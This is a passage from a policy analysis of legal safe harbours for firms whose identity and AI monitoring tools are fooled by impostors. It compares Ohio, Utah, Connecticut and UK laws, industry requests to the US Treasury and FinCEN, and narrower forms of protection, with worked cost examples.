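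When the publisher of a framework issues a final revision, the firm has one year to conform to it. For example, NIST published version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework on 26 February 2024, so an Ohio firm that followed the earlier version had until late February 2025 to conform to the new one. Ohio's legislators didn't have to vote again.

The defence covers claims based on negligence and similar wrongs, but does not stop regulators from acting. The firm must prove that it qualifies. A written program does not count unless the firm complies with it.

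Several states have copied the idea with changes. Utah's 2021 law removes the defence if a firm had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Under that law, a risk assessment doesn't count as actual notice, so a firm can look for its own weaknesses without automatically losing protection. Connecticut's law, also from 2021, shields firms only from punitive damages and gives them six months to adopt a revision. It does not cover gross negligence.

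Automatic updates keep a safe harbour current only if the publisher revises the document often enough. Suppose a similar law had protected banks whose selfie checks followed NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines. NIST issued the third edition in June 2017, with no requirements on injection attacks, and the fourth in July 2025. With a year to adopt the revision, a bank could have kept its protection until July 2026 with no specific defence against injection. By then, FinCEN's deepfake alert would have been 20 months old. Utah's notice clause might end protection sooner, but only if a general alert counted as actual notice.

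| Provision | Who it protects | Steps required | What forfeits protection | Whether the standard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK statutory excuse | Employers, from civil penalties | A prescribed check before work starts, with a record kept | Knowing of the deception, or missing one that was reasonably apparent | Yes for digital services; hardly at all for manual checks |
| California AB 1043 (from January 2027) | Operating system companies and app stores; developers in some cases | Good-faith effort to comply | Lack of good faith; for developers, wilfully ignoring clear evidence of age | Only through the words "available technology" |
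| Texas and Utah app store laws | App developers | Good-faith reliance on the store's age and consent data | Lack of good faith | No schedule |
| Ohio Data Protection Act | Businesses sued after a data breach | A written security program that follows a listed framework | Failing to follow it, or missing the deadline for a revision | Yes, within a year of each revision |

None of these laws would protect a bank that opened an account for an impostor. The British excuse is the closest in subject because it covers identity checks, but the Ohio law is the closest to what a bank would want because it protects against lawsuits from people who suffered losses.

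### What the crypto industry asked for and what Treasury offered

American financial firms have asked for something similar to cover AI compliance tools. In July 2025 the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), required the US Treasury to study new ways of detecting crime involving digital assets. Treasury invited comments from August to October and received more than 220.

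In a 30-page response to the Treasury, Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, asked for safe harbours for firms that use AI to monitor transactions and for firms that connect their monitoring systems through automated interfaces, according to The Block's *‘Bad guys innovate, so must we,’ Coinbase tells Treasury in digital-asset crime* (2025). Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Urges U.S. to Adopt Blockchain to Better Combat Crypto Crime* reports that the protection would go to firms that "responsibly deploy AI" and would depend on governance and outcomes rather than a uniform set of steps.

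Those two criteria, governance and outcomes, can conflict. Governance covers how a firm chose, tested and supervised its tool, which the firm can arrange in advance. Outcomes include the impostors the tool let in. A firm that seeks protection after 400 impostors have opened accounts has a poor outcome almost by definition, so a safe harbour that counted outcomes would be least reliable when the firm needed it.

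The US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (March 2026), which the GENIUS Act required, records firms' complaints about unclear rules. Some firms ran their old rule-based monitoring alongside a machine learning system, at extra cost, and wanted enough certainty about the rules to switch the old one off.

Treasury did not propose a safe harbour for AI tools. It promised to issue guidance, statements of support or answers to common questions, and to study with NIST how NIST's AI risk framework could help financial firms. It also promised guidance on signed credentials for digital identity, which FinCEN and the banking agencies covered in the answers they published in September 2026. Treasury will also explore legislation to help outside providers verify identities and issue credentials that banks can accept. Congress would have to decide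 who is responsible if such a provider were fooled.

Treasury proposes only one safe harbour, a "hold law" that it argues Congress should consider. The law would protect an institution that voluntarily freezes digital assets for a short time while it investigates suspected crime, whereas Coinbase wants protection for firms whose tools might miss something. A firm would at least have to be looking for crime to get Treasury's protection, but a mistaken freeze can still hurt an innocent customer, so Treasury also suggests transparency and consumer safeguards.

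Treasury argues more broadly that regulation should be neutral between technologies, and warns that favouring one could discourage firms from using several tools together. This objection is reasonable against a law that names an approved detector, but weaker against one like Ohio's, which offers a choice of frameworks and lets the firm pick the tools.

The request for a safe harbour came up again in 2026, when FinCEN invited comments on its proposed rule for money-laundering programs. In its *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs*, Coin Center, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency, argues that sophisticated criminals can "trivially" forge the selfies and licence scans that banks collect, while honest customers' copies build up where hackers can steal them. It proposes a pilot in which firms would sign up a limited number of customers, with low transaction limits, using methods that reveal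 less personal data. In return for protection, the firms would give FinCEN combined figures on fraud and stolen accounts.

Coin Center's criticism of scans supports protecting firms that replace them, not firms that rely on them. Protecting those that replace scans is the more attractive idea, but FinCEN would still have to ask how a bank that keeps no images could find impostors it had already accepted.

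#### Bills and resistance

Members of Congress have proposed protections that go further than Treasury's. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, introduced in July 2025, would let a regulated firm test an AI project under an alternative compliance plan approved by its regulator. The regulator would then generally hold the firm to that plan instead of the rules it replaced. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would give AI developers immunity when professionals use their products, as long as the developers publish information about their models and update that information within 30 days of discovering a significant new way that a model fails. Neither bill appears to have become law.

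Consumer advocates have opposed this approach. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a broader bill proposed in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that this would make the public into test subjects. The objection is weaker against a bank's AI monitoring tool, because the bank would still have to look for crime. But people who lose money to an impostor's account would not have agreed to the test either.

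Some legislators have instead restricted the defences firms can use. The privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars a business that developed, changed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A bank sued in California could still argue that it tested and supervised its selfie tool carefully, but not that the tool alone made the decision.

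### Does the case for protection hold up?

Supporters of a safe harbour usually argue that firms won't adopt better tools while they fear blame for the tools' mistakes, that the attacker is the real wrongdoer, and that it is unfair to judge a firm with hindsight.

#### Certainty and better tools

Treasury's comments support the first premise to some extent, since a bank that pays for two monitoring systems because it doesn't trust regulators to accept one is wasting money. But that bank fears criticism of the new tool even if it works, and guidance can address that fear without excusing failures. American regulators took a similar approach in December 2018, when FinCEN and the banking agencies said that an unsuccessful pilot of a new monitoring method would not by itself lead to criticism. They added that if AI found suspicious activity the old system had missed, they wouldn't automatically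 conclude that the old system was inadequate.

Firms have also adopted new tools without legal protection. Commenters told Treasury that firms with substantial exposure to digital assets already use software to trace payments on public ledgers. British websites completed tens of millions of age checks in the six months after their duty to run them began, although a certificate gave them no immunity. A legal duty seems to encourage adoption at least as well as a safe harbour does. The argument that firms need protection to adopt new tools is stronger for small firms, which can't easily judge a vendor's claims or afford a lawyer to defend their choice.

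A legislator who wants to give firms certainty has to write down the required steps, and criminals can read them too. Suppose a law protected any bank whose selfie tool had passed a presentation attack test. Banks would buy certified tools, and attackers would concentrate on injection, which the test does not cover. If 80 of 100 banks chose the same certified product, a single new method would work against all 80.

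This objection depends on what the list contains. If it requires firms to detect known fakes, attackers have a reason to make new ones. A requirement for a valid digital signature is much harder to exploit, because a criminal who has read the rule still can't forge the signature. A fixed list is therefore safer for checking signed credentials than for judging whether a face is real, but firms mostly want protection for judging faces.

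#### The attacker's wrongdoing

The man who beat ABN AMRO's check clearly did wrong, but a court can rarely recover enough from such a person to compensate everyone he harmed. Someone innocent, or at least less guilty, must then bear the rest of the loss, either the bank or the victims. Protecting the bank leaves that loss with the victims, who had no say in which tool the bank used.

The British employer's excuse avoids this difficulty because a penalty for illegal working goes to the government, so forgiving it takes no compensation from anyone. An employer that was fooled has also usually gained little from the fraud beyond the labour it paid for. But when a bank opens an account for an impostor, other people may lose their savings through it. A legislator who copied the employer's excuse into banking law might not notice that these victims would bear the cost of excusing the bank.

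The attacker's guilt can be a good argument against fining a careful bank, because a fine expresses blame and it can be unjust to blame the bank for a skilled criminal's work. But it has little bearing on whether the bank should help repay the people who lost money.

#### Hindsight

The best argument for a safe harbour is that regulators and courts may judge firms with hindsight. A regulator who examines a 2026 selfie check in 2029 will know which attacks became common in between, and may think the bank should have foreseen them. A firm can't be sure its judge will be as careful about hindsight as the one in the Experi-Metal case, and defending itself is expensive even if it wins.

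A safe harbour solves this by fixing the standard on the day of the check. Under the British rulebook, the employer receives a record of the certificate in force that day, which fixes the standard precisely. A duty of care judged by what the firm reasonably knew should in principle lead to the same answer. The main benefit of the safe harbour is that it makes that answer quicker and cheaper to prove.

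Firms may stop improving once they qualify for a safe harbour. In June 2024, Florida's governor vetoed a bill resembling Ohio's law, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect consumers' data. Ohio's legislators had anticipated this criticism and stated that their law was an incentive, not a minimum standard. Courts appear to have decided few cases under Ohio's law, so there is little evidence of how firms respond to it.

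The governor has a point when protection is complete, because a bank that bears no losses has little financial reason to prevent them. But the objection depends on firms otherwise doing more than the minimum. A small firm that would otherwise have no security program is better off following a framework to gain a legal defence, and so are its customers. A safe harbour therefore probably improves the weakest firms and holds back some of the strongest.

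### Narrower kinds of protection

Most of these objections concern protection that is complete, permanent and free of further duties. A legislator can limit it in each respect.

#### Covering fines but not repayment

One option is to excuse a careful firm from penalties but leave it responsible for losses. Connecticut's law is a mild version, since it removes punitive damages but not ordinary compensation.

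The table uses the American bank from earlier sections, whose tool admits 210 impostors a year at a loss of $5,000 each, or $1.05 million a year. A better tool would cost $400,000 a year and stop 80% of the losses. Suppose the old tool meets the safe harbour's conditions, and that without a safe harbour a regulator would fine the bank $500,000 for keeping the old tool.

| Protection | Bank's cost if it keeps the old tool | Bank's cost if it buys the better tool | Cheaper choice for the bank | Losses left with victims |
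|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.55 million | $610,000 | Better tool | None |
| From fines only | $1.05 million | $610,000 | Better tool | None |
| From fines and repayment | Nothing | $400,000 | Old tool | $1.05 million |

A bank protected only from fines would still choose the better tool because the losses alone justify it, but a bank with full protection would not, and the victims would bear the whole loss. This comparison assumes that victims can make the bank repay them, which American law often prevents. Where they can't, protection from fines alone removes nearly all of the bank's liability.

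Britain has partly solved that problem for one kind of fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the country's main instant payment system, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. If a victim sends £20,000 to an account that an impostor opened with a generated face, the bank that opened the account generally owes £10,000, however good its selfie check was. A safe harbour from fines would be much less dangerous alongside a rule like this, because the bank would still have a financial reason to catch impostors.

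The split between fines and repayment doesn't work for age checks. A child who gets past one may be harmed, but nobody normally calculates that harm and compensates the child. Protecting firms from fines would therefore protect them almost completely, and a legislator would have to rely on the other limits.

#### Protection that expires

A safe harbour can depend on a certificate that expires, as it does for British digital checks. An expiry date suits face checks better than Ohio's method, which depends on how often a standards body revises a document. A one-year limit would have ended protection for a 2017 face check in 2018 unless the tool had passed a new test, and that test would have had to include new attacks to be useful.

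A fixed date is still too late when an attack spreads in weeks. Following Utah's data law, the rule could also end protection early if a firm learns of a threat and doesn't act in a reasonable time. Firms might then avoid learning about threats, so Utah's exception for risk assessments is useful. It would let a bank hire testers to attack its own tool without losing protection as soon as they succeed. The bank would have to fix what they found, or at least limit payments from new accounts while it worked on a fix.

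#### Protection in return for reports

Coin Center's pilot and the RISE Act both offer protection in exchange for information. Under a similar rule for selfie checks, a firm that reported a defeat to its regulator and vendor within, say, 14 days and fixed the weakness would keep its protection for that defeat. This should make firms less afraid to admit defeats.

A firm that doesn't look for impostors will have few to report, so the condition should also require a search. The bank could re-examine a random sample of recent accounts every few months, for instance by contacting customers through details that did not come from the application. If one account in 500 is false, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two false accounts on average, and would contain none roughly one time in seven. One sample is too small to measure a tool's error rate precisely, but a bank that sampled quarterly for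 a year would be very unlikely to miss a problem of that size, as long as its checks could detect the impostors in the sample.

Sampling costs money and bothers genuine customers, so a small firm might prefer to let its vendor run the search across all the vendor's clients. The vendor has more cases to compare and, where privacy law allows, could spot the same face under different names. But the vendor would be looking for evidence against its own product, so a legislator who accepted that arrangement would need an outside auditor to check the results.
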